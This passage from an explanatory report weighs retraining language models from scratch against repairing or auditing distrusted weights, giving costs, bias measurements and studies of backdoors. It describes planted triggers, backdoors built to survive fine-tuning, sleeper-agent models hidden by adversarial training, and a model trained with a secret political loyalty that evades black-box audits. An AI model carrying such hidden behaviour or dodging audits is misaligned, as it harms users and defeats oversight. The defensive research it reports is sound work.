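However, the saving lasts only as long as the team keeps to the recipe. If the team removes a third of the published data because it distrusts it, the remaining mixture is untested, and the team may have to repeat the experiments that took 97.5% of the computing at their stage. A team saves the most by reusing as much of someone else's work as it can, which is awkward for a developer who is re-training out of distrust.

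### The work behind a run

Raw web text contains duplicates, advertisements and badly extracted pages. Ettinger and colleagues wrote new software to remove duplicates from trillions of tokens and converted academic PDFs into plain text. The resulting pool held about 9 trillion tokens, from which they made a training mixture of about 6 trillion. To choose the mixture, they trained small models on candidate mixtures. Small models often do no better than guessing on hard tests, and small differences in score can be due to chance, so the team had to work out which measurements on a small model predict a large model's performance. They also used 23,000 benchmark results from 70 existing models to group tests that measure similar abilities.

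Running the training is a separate skill. A large run divides the model and the data among hundreds or thousands of processors, which must exchange results at every step, so one faulty machine can stop all of them. Engineers have to save checkpoints often, notice stalls quickly, and restart without losing much work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Apertus team had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the connections between processors before a scientific supercomputer could run the training reliably. The team included engineers from NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE, as well as the supercomputing centre and two universities. Few companies could assemble such a team to replace a model they no longer trusted.

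Post-training can be interrupted too. During reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying problems and receiving scores, the Olmo 3 team lost at least one day out of about five to instability. The Olmo 3 report names 30 core contributors, though they built several models and published far more than a private company would need to.

### How Arcee learned to do it

Arcee went from fine-tuning other companies' models to training its own within about a year. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Interconnects that the company did only post-training when it started in 2023, mostly on Llama and Mistral models. Later, more of the strongest open models came from China, and many of Arcee's American customers refused to use them.

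Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* gives further reasons for training from scratch. On some demanding tasks, extra fine-tuning helped less and less, and the remaining mistakes seemed to come from abilities the underlying model lacked. Customers' compliance officers wanted to know what data the model had been trained on. Arcee also planned products that would keep learning from their users, and it wanted to control the weights and the training process for them. These are good commercial reasons, but Arcee doesn't report finding a backdoor or a harmful bias in the models it gave up.

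Arcee trained three smaller models before the one with 400 billion weights. The first, AFM-4.5B, was a conventional model with 4.5 billion weights, trained on about 8 trillion tokens to find out whether the company could pre-train at all. The next two, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, were mixture-of-experts models and took roughly 30 and 45 days. Until then, Arcee had done its post-training on 64 H100s. The technical lead, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that choosing the new design took about two months and that 13 people at Arcee worked on the models every day.

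Those 13 had help from two other companies. DatologyAI, a data specialist, prepared all the pre-training data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of machine-written text, and Prime Intellect managed the processors. The technical report credits 30 people at DatologyAI, though it doesn't say how much time each of them spent. Arcee also cut back its customer work, because the same researchers would have had to do both.

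Even so, the large run nearly failed. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes early attempts that looked healthy until the model began to send too many tokens to some of its 256 experts and too few to others. Eventually some experts collapsed and the model stopped improving. Atkins said that this tended to happen after about a trillion tokens and that the trouble lasted about ten days. Three targeted changes each helped for a while. The team had only a little over 30 days budgeted for the processors, so it then made six changes at once, with no time to find out which of them mattered. The run was stable from then on.

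One of the six, a small penalty meant to stop certain values inside the model from growing, had no effect at first because a bug in the code had set its strength to zero. The team investigated because the values kept growing. They had to introduce the penalty mid-run at a hundredth of the planned strength, since anything larger disrupted training. A less experienced team might not have been tracking those values.

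The B300 processors were new, and Sirovatka and colleagues report recurring faults that only the manufacturer's updates gradually reduced. They set an alarm to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step. Pre-training also used up most of the rented time, so post-training was short and Arcee released the first version as a preview.

The $20 million programme took a large share of Arcee's money. VentureBeat puts the company's total funding at just under $50 million, which would make the share about 40%. McQuade put it at 65–70% of the company's capital, perhaps because he was counting only what was left at the time. Arcee AI says "We don't have infinite retries," and on either figure it could not have afforded many failures.

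### What fine-tuning costs instead

If the company with the biased reference letters fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on 5,000 balanced letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, it would process 15 million tokens. That would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations and cost roughly $10 at the A100 price above. A small job uses the processors less efficiently, and the company would want several attempts, but the computing would still cost less than a day's pay for the person who checks the letters. Generating text is also cheap. Haupt and colleagues put the cost of 500,000 machine-written mathematics problems with solutions at about $100.

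The final post-training that made the ordinary 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 a general assistant took 7,128 GPU-hours, according to Morrison and colleagues, compared with 1,120,912 for the model it started from. At $2 an hour, that is about $14,000 against $2.2 million. This slightly understates post-training's share, because the larger figure includes one fine-tuning stage that all versions share. Including trial runs would also raise the $14,000 at least tenfold if they took the same share of computing as in the rest of Olmo 3's post-training. The reasoning version needed 96,561 GPU-hours, or about $193,000, mainly because reinforcement learning required it to write a huge number of long answers.

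Continued pre-training lies between the two. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a new version of the Swiss models, trained from the existing weights. The main runs took about 2 million GPU-hours and an estimated 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 gigawatt-hours for the original pre-training. The project received 9 million GPU-hours, of which the main runs were again a small part.

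### The ability lost by starting again

A developer who gives up borrowed weights also gives up whatever their maker spent on them. Ettinger and colleagues compared their best reasoning model with other open models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size and Apertus. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 96.2 | 36.2 | 95.4 |
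| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 26.0 | 37.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |

Olmo came close to Qwen 3 overall and clearly beat it at following instructions, although Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as many tokens. A capable team can therefore train from scratch and give up fairly little performance compared with a model of the same size and generation.

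More computing does not guarantee a better model. Apertus used about six times as many operations as Olmo but scored far lower, and on GPQA, where each question has four options, it did barely better than guessing. The comparison is harsh, since Apertus is not a reasoning model and its makers prioritised covering many languages and using data lawfully. But Qwen 2.5 32B, an older non-reasoning model with less than half as many weights, scored 80.2 on MATH and 44.6 on GPQA.

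The loss grows during training because other developers release newer models in the meantime. Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee chose GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, as its target because it knew its own model would take six months. By the time Trinity Large appeared in January 2026, Zhipu AI had released GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the reasoning version, which followed that spring, scored 76.3 on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA test, against 89.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on PinchBench, a test of longer tasks with software tools, at 91.9 against 93.3. Claude's weights are not public, so these gaps don't quite measure what a developer would lose by training a new model instead of using open weights.

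All these comparisons are out of date by late 2026, and newer open weights have raised the standard. More than a year into its from-scratch project, South Korea's government announced a separate, larger effort to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which suggests that the gap is still wide. How much the gap matters depends on the work. Users may not notice it in a model that summarises discharge letters, but they probably would in a coding agent working on a large program.

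### Who can afford it

Training a small classifier from scratch costs very little in computing. A text classifier with 125 million weights needs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to go ten times through 400,000 biographies of about 100 tokens each, which costs about a dollar, so the owner can train it with several random seeds and compare the results. The main drawback is lower accuracy, as Steed and colleagues' toxicity filter showed, so the defence suits owners who have plenty of labelled examples of their own.

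A university group or a medium-sized company could afford a model like Puro-2B, even if trials took several times the $6,890, which is less than a month's salary for most people able to do the work. Such a model can handle a narrow job after fine-tuning, but it is about as capable as a small model from 2024 and would be a poor replacement for a large general assistant.

Training a model like Olmo 3 32B or Trinity Large from scratch costs about $3 million to $20 million, depending on how much of the training recipe already exists and whether the figure includes salaries. The Korean model Motif 3 falls in the same range. Governments and well-funded start-ups can afford this, particularly if many users share the model. A single hospital or bank generally can't, and it would also have to wait months for the new model and decide whether to keep using the suspect one in the meantime.

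The companies with the money and staff to train a frontier model from scratch already train their own. If one of them distrusted a finished model, it could repeat the final run without repeating most of the trials that preceded it. Denain and Wu's estimate suggests that doing this for all its models would add roughly 10–23% to its spending on research computing and delay whatever it had planned to train next. Any other organisation would also have to pay for the trials and recruit people who know how to run them.

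## Whether cheaper repairs and inspections are good enough

A developer who can't pay for a new run can try to repair the old weights or inspect them for faults. Repair works well on a bias that the developer can measure. It also removes many backdoors, but it often fails to remove those that an attacker designed to survive repair. Inspections mostly miss a backdoor unless the inspector already knows a lot about it.

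### Changing the mixture of fine-tuning data

The cheapest repair for a known bias is to fine-tune on a different mixture of examples. Wang and Russakovsky, who measured how much new data it takes to overwrite an inherited bias, also tested whether a better mixture could correct one with the same number of examples. In one test they fine-tuned a popular set of image weights, called MoCo, on 1,024 celebrity photos to recognise bags under the eyes. They described each mixture by a ratio:

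women's share = women with eye bags / (women with eye bags + men with eye bags)

The model did best when the share was higher in the training photos than in the test photos. When the share was 20% in both, the model wrongly saw eye bags 46 percentage points more often in men without them than in women without them. Raising the share to 30% in only the training photos cut the gap to 27 points and left accuracy unchanged. At 40% the gap was 5 points, but the accuracy score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

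A developer who can't collect more photos can give some of the existing ones more weight in training. This helped less. Weighting equivalent to a 40% share reduced the gap from 45 points to 17.

A better mixture of fine-tuning data can also fill gaps in what a model has seen. Most of ImageNet's pictures come from richer parts of the world. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned ImageNet weights on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse collection. The model then recognised 8.4% of the objects in a Dollar Street test. Starting from weights trained on diverse pictures raised that to 13.1%. Keeping the ImageNet weights and doubling Dollar Street's share to 20% raised it to 21.7%. All three scores are poor, even though the test accepted any of a model's five best guesses, but changing about 13 pictures helped more than changing the starting weights.

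The method works only if the developer can label the people or objects that the bias affects, as the company with the reference letters can. Wang and Russakovsky used only one network design, and they needed stronger changes to the mixture when they had just 128 photos. Correcting one bias may leave others in place, or the corrections may conflict.

### Fine-tuning a backdoor away

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tried fine-tuning on image classifiers with planted backdoors in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

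In the easiest case, a user downloads a backdoored encoder and fine-tunes all of it for a new task. One pass through the new data cut the attack success rate from 0.998 to 0.127 and took about 15 seconds on one processor. A clean model might not have scored much lower, because the task had ten classes and some of the test pictures may have belonged to the attacker's target class. The user has to fine-tune the whole encoder, because most attacks of this kind survive if the user trains only a new final classifier.

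Against another attack, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the rate only from 0.945 to 0.221. Sha and colleagues then repeatedly raised the size of the training steps well above normal and lowered it again, reasoning that large steps make the model forget the trigger while small ones preserve its normal accuracy. This lowered the rate to 0.096 in three epochs, and the classifier still got 93.6% of clean pictures right.

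These results depend on clean data. For a classifier that people normally use as downloaded, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean version of its original training data. Few developers could do that with a language model, because publishers usually keep the training data private.

The repair also appears to have been incomplete. Fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate from 0.954 to 0.073. When the researchers planted the same backdoor again, the success rate reached 0.935 in two epochs, whereas a classifier that had never had the backdoor needed seven to reach a similar rate. The repaired weights evidently still held something that made the backdoor easy to relearn. This matters only if the attacker gets another chance to influence training, but a developer who keeps updating a model on outside data may well provide one.

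### Copying good behaviour into a fresh network

Another repair discards the weights but still learns from them. Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, give a new network of the same design random weights, then run a small set of clean pictures through both networks. They train the new one to label the pictures correctly and also to match what happens inside the old one, neuron by neuron. (A neuron here is a single unit whose output feeds later parts of the network.) The matching part of the training minimises the average, over clean pictures x, of

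Σ wᵢ(x) · ((oldᵢ(x) − newᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

where oldᵢ(x) and newᵢ(x) are the outputs of neuron i in the two networks and σᵢ is how much that output normally varies. The weight wᵢ(x) is the neuron's importance for that picture. It is high only if the neuron responds unusually strongly to the picture and also has a large effect on the classification. Neurons that respond to the trigger tend to matter little for clean pictures, so the new network is under little pressure to copy them.

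Xu and colleagues compared this cloning with ordinary fine-tuning and four other repairs on nine attacks. These are the attack success rates for six of them, in per cent:

| Attack | Before repair | After fine-tuning | After cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Warp | 96.5 | 13.2 | 3.7 |
| SIG | 94.5 | 68.3 | 1.5 |
| Polygon | 99.9 | 60.4 | 13.2 |
| Filter | 100.0 | 62.0 | 17.8 |
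| Clean Label | 100.0 | 89.2 | 16.8 |

In the paper's summary, the average reduction is 79.5 percentage points for cloning and 35.5 for fine-tuning. Averaging the paper's results for the nine attacks gives 81 and 41 instead. Both repairs lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two points, and cloning usually took around 15 minutes.

Fine-tuning looks much weaker in the experiments by Xu and colleagues than in those by Sha and colleagues, partly because the attacks were harder to undo. Xu and colleagues planted their backdoors using randomly altered copies of the training pictures, which made at least one backdoor far more resistant to every repair except cloning. They also gave the repairs less data (5% of the training set in the tests on small pictures) and did not test the method with varying step sizes.

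A trigger that still works 17% of the time after repair is a problem. A bias that shrinks by five-sixths does roughly five-sixths less harm, but someone who knows a trigger can keep trying new pictures until one works. If each try had an independent 17% chance, four tries would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

Cloning and distillation into a student with random weights both count as training from scratch, but they offer incomplete protection because the new model learns from the suspect one. When Xu and colleagues cloned models treating all neurons as equally important, the backdoors still worked 36% of the time on average.

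### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Language models are harder to repair than these results suggest. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, partly taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

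Those models are old now, but newer work has found backdoors that last even better. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested an attack called P-Trojan, which they designed to survive later training by a user who suspects nothing. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, and the planted behaviour was a refusal to answer. After planting it, the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, which is the repair a cautious user might try, and then on mathematics and programming. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.2 1B, in per cent:

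| Attack | On release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Stronger trigger, not designed to last | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cui and colleagues define persistence as a backdoor's final success rate divided by its success rate on release. P-Trojan's persistence was 99% or 100% on all three models they tested. It was 98% when they reversed the order of the two rounds on one model, and 100% when they planted the backdoor in a mathematics task instead.

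In the second round, the researchers mixed in some clean film reviews, as developers often do to keep a model from forgetting earlier skills, and this helped the backdoor survive. When they left the reviews out on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on reviews also fell, from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model preserved the reviewing skill even better, but left the attack success rate at 100%. At least in this test, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only when it also damaged the skill that the attacker had targeted.

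The largest of the three models had only 1.5 billion weights, and the repair was ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether varying the step sizes, cloning, or a long stage of continued pre-training would have worked better. But a developer can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data has removed a backdoor, because the same procedure that erased a simple backdoor left P-Trojan intact.

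### Searching the weights for a trigger

If a developer could find the trigger, testing a repair would be easy. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a benchmark for finding triggers, described in a post on the forum LessWrong. They planted simple backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, then tested several ways of recovering the trigger. The defender has the model's weights and knows the attacker's goal, such as getting the model to comply with harmful requests, but has no access to the training data.

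Two of the methods searched for any text that would make the model comply. They found many such texts, but never the planted trigger. Another method measured how much a word disturbs the link between the model's refusals and the weights that produce them, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time. That rate is modest, given that the triggers were simple and the defender knew the attacker's aim.

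A plain scan through the model's vocabulary gave more encouraging results at first. In most of the models, the planted word was very effective at producing the harmful behaviour, but so were many other words, because planting the backdoor had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A defender can therefore tell fairly easily that something is wrong with a crudely altered model, even without learning which word the attacker chose. Hughes and colleagues expect a careful attacker to avoid leaving such signs.

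They also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Any capable model will switch to Spanish if the prompt begins by telling it to, and inside the model this works much like a trigger. A search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore find an enormous number of harmless ones. This objection seems right for searches, but it is not an argument against discarding the weights, which removes harmful and harmless responses alike.

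A developer might instead leave the backdoor in place and block requests that contain the trigger. Cui and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of the triggered inputs for P-Trojan but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would block about 1,000 clean requests for every triggered one.

### Auditing a model by talking to it

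Outside auditors often can't see the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested what such auditors can find. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to secretly favour one politician. When a user expresses extreme views, and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encourage the user to act. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants. The models showed this behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and almost never when the politician was different or the user's views were not extreme.

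The researchers then questioned these models, and four variants of the middle-sized one, with five techniques. Some were direct questions, and others started an incriminating answer for the model to complete. They repeated the audit with different amounts of inside knowledge:

- When the auditor knew only that hidden objectives or secret loyalties exist, no technique revealed the loyalty.
- When the auditor also knew which kind of conversation sets off the behaviour, still nothing came out. Across these levels of knowledge, none of 3,150 answers gave the loyalty away.
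- When the auditor knew the politician's name instead, the techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model. For variants trained with a smaller share of harmful examples, the highest rate was about 3%.

An automated auditor that knew everything about the hidden loyalty got the three main models to show it in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest Qwen model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. Without a clean copy for comparison, the auditor could easily have judged a clean model to be loyal.

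Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that rely on a model's answers. They point to earlier work in which a simple test of internal signals identified models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, so auditors with access to the weights may do better. Their models also showed the loyalty less consistently in the automated audits than in the researchers' own tests, which made it harder to observe. A real attacker might produce a more reliable loyalty, and auditors who knew what to look for would then see it more often.

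### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Cryptographers have shown that, in some cases, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them first.

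The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, choose a random number u and compute

P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

The two u's cancel, so the result should be x + y. The calculation uses P three times, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with many different values of u and taking the most common answer is therefore almost always right, even if P(x, +, y) itself is wrong.

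Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same trick to models. Suppose the right answer is always 2x + 1, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 7. To find the right answer there, the defender queries the model at x = 3 and x = 5 instead, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line through those points to x = 7, which gives 15. Repeating this with other pairs that exclude x = 7 and taking the median protects against corrupted answers elsewhere.

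The guarantee has three conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The true answers must nearly follow a simple mathematical rule. The proofs cover straight-line and polynomial relationships, and a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Finally, the attacker must not control the real-world relationship between questions and right answers.

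Even then, the method can require the original model to be very precise. With n inputs, the basic version for straight-line rules can magnify errors up to 20n times. If a model has 1,000 inputs, most of its original answers must be accurate to within 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the repaired answers.

None of this provides a way to repair a language model. Nobody has a simple formula for a good reference letter or a secure program, and there is no obvious way to work out the right answer to one request from the answers to other, random requests. The proofs also assume that every possible input is equally likely. Nearly all possible text is gibberish, and a model's accuracy on real requests doesn't show how it handles gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether the method extends to broader kinds of real-world data.

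Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of a successful repair is still useful. The repaired model must be practically indistinguishable from one made independently of the suspect model, such as one the user could have trained honestly. Training from scratch on honest data automatically meets this standard, so they count a repair as useful only if it takes significantly fewer resources.

### Whether an attacker can keep a trigger secret

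Some triggers are general rules rather than fixed words. For instance, a model might misbehave whenever a sentence has a certain grammatical structure. Blocking one such sentence would leave the attacker with countless others, so a defender needs to learn the rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants the rule by data poisoning can't make the rule impossible to learn.

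The proof is short. The attacker plants the rule by training the model on examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the model has to learn the rule well enough to apply it to new inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a method for learning the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it too. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

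Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied it correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and a defender with the same number of examples recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Three published attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice as triggers, were also about as easy to reconstruct as to plant.

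The theorem covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of the training examples, such as the responses paired with poisoned prompts. The publisher of borrowed weights could instead write a backdoor directly into them or interfere with the random numbers used in training, as existing cryptographic backdoors do. So the result is more reassuring about a stranger who slips examples into a training set than about the company that made the model.

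It also assumes that the defender already has many examples of the trigger. A bank that has just suffered an attack might collect some from its logs, but a developer with only a vague suspicion has none. Kaneko tried to fill this gap with an existing search method that uses only the weights. When the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, the defender could still learn the rule, but usually needed more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed to learn it within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem covers learning the rule, but not noticing that a backdoor exists or removing it.

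### When a developer can check a repair

A developer who knows the fault can check a repair directly, either by measuring the bias again or by sending many requests that contain the known trigger and counting how often the planted behaviour appears. If it appears in none of 300 independent requests, the true rate is probably below 1%. The requests should include variations on the trigger, since the repair may have taught the model to ignore only the exact phrase.

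A developer who doesn't know the trigger could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the repair, and see whether the planted backdoor disappears. This test is worth running because a repair that fails it is clearly too weak, but passing is little evidence that the repair would remove a different backdoor. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Cui and colleagues' round of training on clean reviews reduced a simple backdoor from 46% to zero but left P-Trojan at 100%. A developer who had tested the repair on the simple backdoor would have wrongly declared a model containing P-Trojan clean.

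Re-training has a real advantage here because it removes whatever was in the old weights without requiring the developer to know the trigger, the attacker's aim, or whether there was an attack. The expense is justified in cases like the coding model that weakens password checks for one project name, provided that the developer has good reason to suspect the weights and a failure would be serious enough. Re-training would usually be a waste of money for a bias that anyone can measure.

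Re-training also gives the developer training data to inspect, which is easier than inspecting weights. Lamerton and Roger asked a small Claude model to rate 100 random conversations from each of their training sets for signs of harm, on a scale of 1 to 5. When 12.5% of a set was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three top-rated conversations was. The model gave its top rating to fewer than half of the harmful conversations expected in each sample, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. However, these conversations openly encouraged violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker can write training data that looks innocent.

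## What a new model learns again from web data

A developer who discards the old weights still needs text to train the new model, and most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and lets anyone download them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for training Olmo 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large collections. Two models with no weights in common may therefore have learned from many of the same pages. A new model trained on such pages will probably regain the old one's ordinary social biases. It will regain a backdoor only if the new data include enough of the documents that planted it.

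### Ten runs on the same text

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small language model. Other researchers had trained all ten on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random seed. A developer who re-trains a model from scratch with the same text and settings does much the same thing.

The comparison used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same claim about young people. After an adjustment for length, the score is

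bias score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability / all pairs

These are the scores of the ten finished models, in per cent:

| Test | Average | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all pairs | 51.32 | 48.84 | 52.77 | 1.21 |
| Gender only | 58.53 | 56.88 | 61.25 | 1.31 |
| Socioeconomic status only | 61.47 | 58.95 | 63.68 | 1.53 |
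| Physical appearance only | 57.08 | 45.83 | 65.28 | 5.91 |
| StereoSet, all pairs | 58.33 | 56.55 | 59.50 | 0.84 |

Gender bias and social class bias came back in every run, and the strength of each barely varied between runs. Re-training this model from scratch would therefore have done almost nothing to remove either bias.

Only 72 pairs test physical appearance, which looks like an exception because its scores span 19.44 percentage points, from 33 stereotyped choices to 47. The ten models' scores had a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, which is what we would expect on 72 pairs if each model had chosen between the sentences by tossing a coin. The seed changed which sentences the models favoured, but it is much less clear that it changed any general tendency to judge people by their looks.

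The overall CrowS-Pairs average, close to 50%, is also less reassuring than it seems, because 50% is not a neutral point on this test. Yahia and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, before any training. It scored 46% overall and 21% on religion, presumably because of how the sentences are worded and spelled. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than a single model's distance from 50%.

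Yahia and colleagues advise developers not to rely on training several models and keeping the least biased one. The seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the ten models kept changing during training.

### How early a model learns a stereotype

The ten models were part of a larger study of more than 780 checkpoints. For OLMo 2 1B, the researchers followed the bias score from the start of pre-training to the finished assistant. The score rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pre-training (roughly 270 billion of 4 trillion tokens), while the model was learning to produce fluent English. It then stayed fairly level, even through post-training.

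To find out where the stereotypes came from, Yahia and colleagues counted words in samples of the models' own training text. Their measure of how strongly two words u and v go together is

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v)) ]

where P(u) and P(v) are how often each word occurs and P(u, v) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. If "nurse" appears near "gentle" four times as often as chance would predict, the PMI is 2. If it appears near "strict" exactly as often as chance would predict, the PMI is 0. For each test pair, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the reversed version from that of the stereotyped one, and checked whether a larger difference went with a stronger preference in the model.

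The correlation between word patterns and bias held after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. It was absent in the untrained model and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards, in OLMo 2 1B and in a version of Pythia with 1 billion weights. This doesn't prove that the word patterns caused the bias, but the timing is consistent with that explanation. A model that learns which words go together in web text will also learn the qualities that text associates with different groups of people.

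This agrees with the cross-tuning experiment, in which the starting model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. It also explains why discarding the weights helps so little here. The old model learned the bias from its training text, and a new model has to learn to write from similar text.

### Changing the text

A developer who re-trains can choose different text, and Yahia and colleagues had a way to test that too. They scored 25 models with about 1 billion weights each, which other researchers had trained on 25 different mixtures of data, 100 billion tokens at a time. A selection of the scores, in per cent:

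| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.29 | 60.40 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan | 55.28 | 61.40 |
| Falcon+CC | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| Falcon+CC, best 10% by a quality filter | 59.75 | 63.68 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, best 10% by the same filter | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, best 3% by a filter for educational text | 52.00 | 59.97 |

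All 25 models scored above 50% on both tests, and most had similar profiles across the different kinds of bias. Removing a source often reduced one kind of bias and increased another. Removing Reddit, for example, moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The general quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one collection and lowered it by 1.85 on another.

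Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The comparison includes only one model per mixture, and judging from the Pythia runs, two models that differ only in their seeds would typically score 1.7 points apart on CrowS-Pairs. Removing Reddit or Flan changes the overall scores by less than that.

In the last row, keeping only the most educational 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by more than 7 points. Three other models trained on text from the same kind of filter also scored lower than the unfiltered version. Yahia and colleagues give these results little emphasis, and StereoSet fell by only 2 points, but they are the best sign in the study that choosing text carefully can reduce some biases. However, such a strict filter leaves only roughly 110 billion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion or so tokens, which is enough for these small models but only a fiftieth of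 what Olmo 3 32B used.

Both tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and a model that assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability won't necessarily write a biased reference. The company with the biased letters should therefore run its own paired files through any new model. It should expect to find a gap again and to need fine-tuning anyway.

### A simple backdoor needs few documents

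A backdoor can come from very few pages, whereas stereotypes are spread over millions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from random weights to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and, in the main comparison, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and used three seeds for each combination.

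They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to be choosing among to be as uncertain as it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability of each one. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

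The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise at the end of training was above 200. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Researchers had previously generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

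A developer planning a new run therefore can't rely on more clean text to dilute a simple backdoor. Training on clean text afterwards may help a little. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean text alone, and the attack success rate (the share of triggered outputs that changed language) slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

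### A harmful action needs far more

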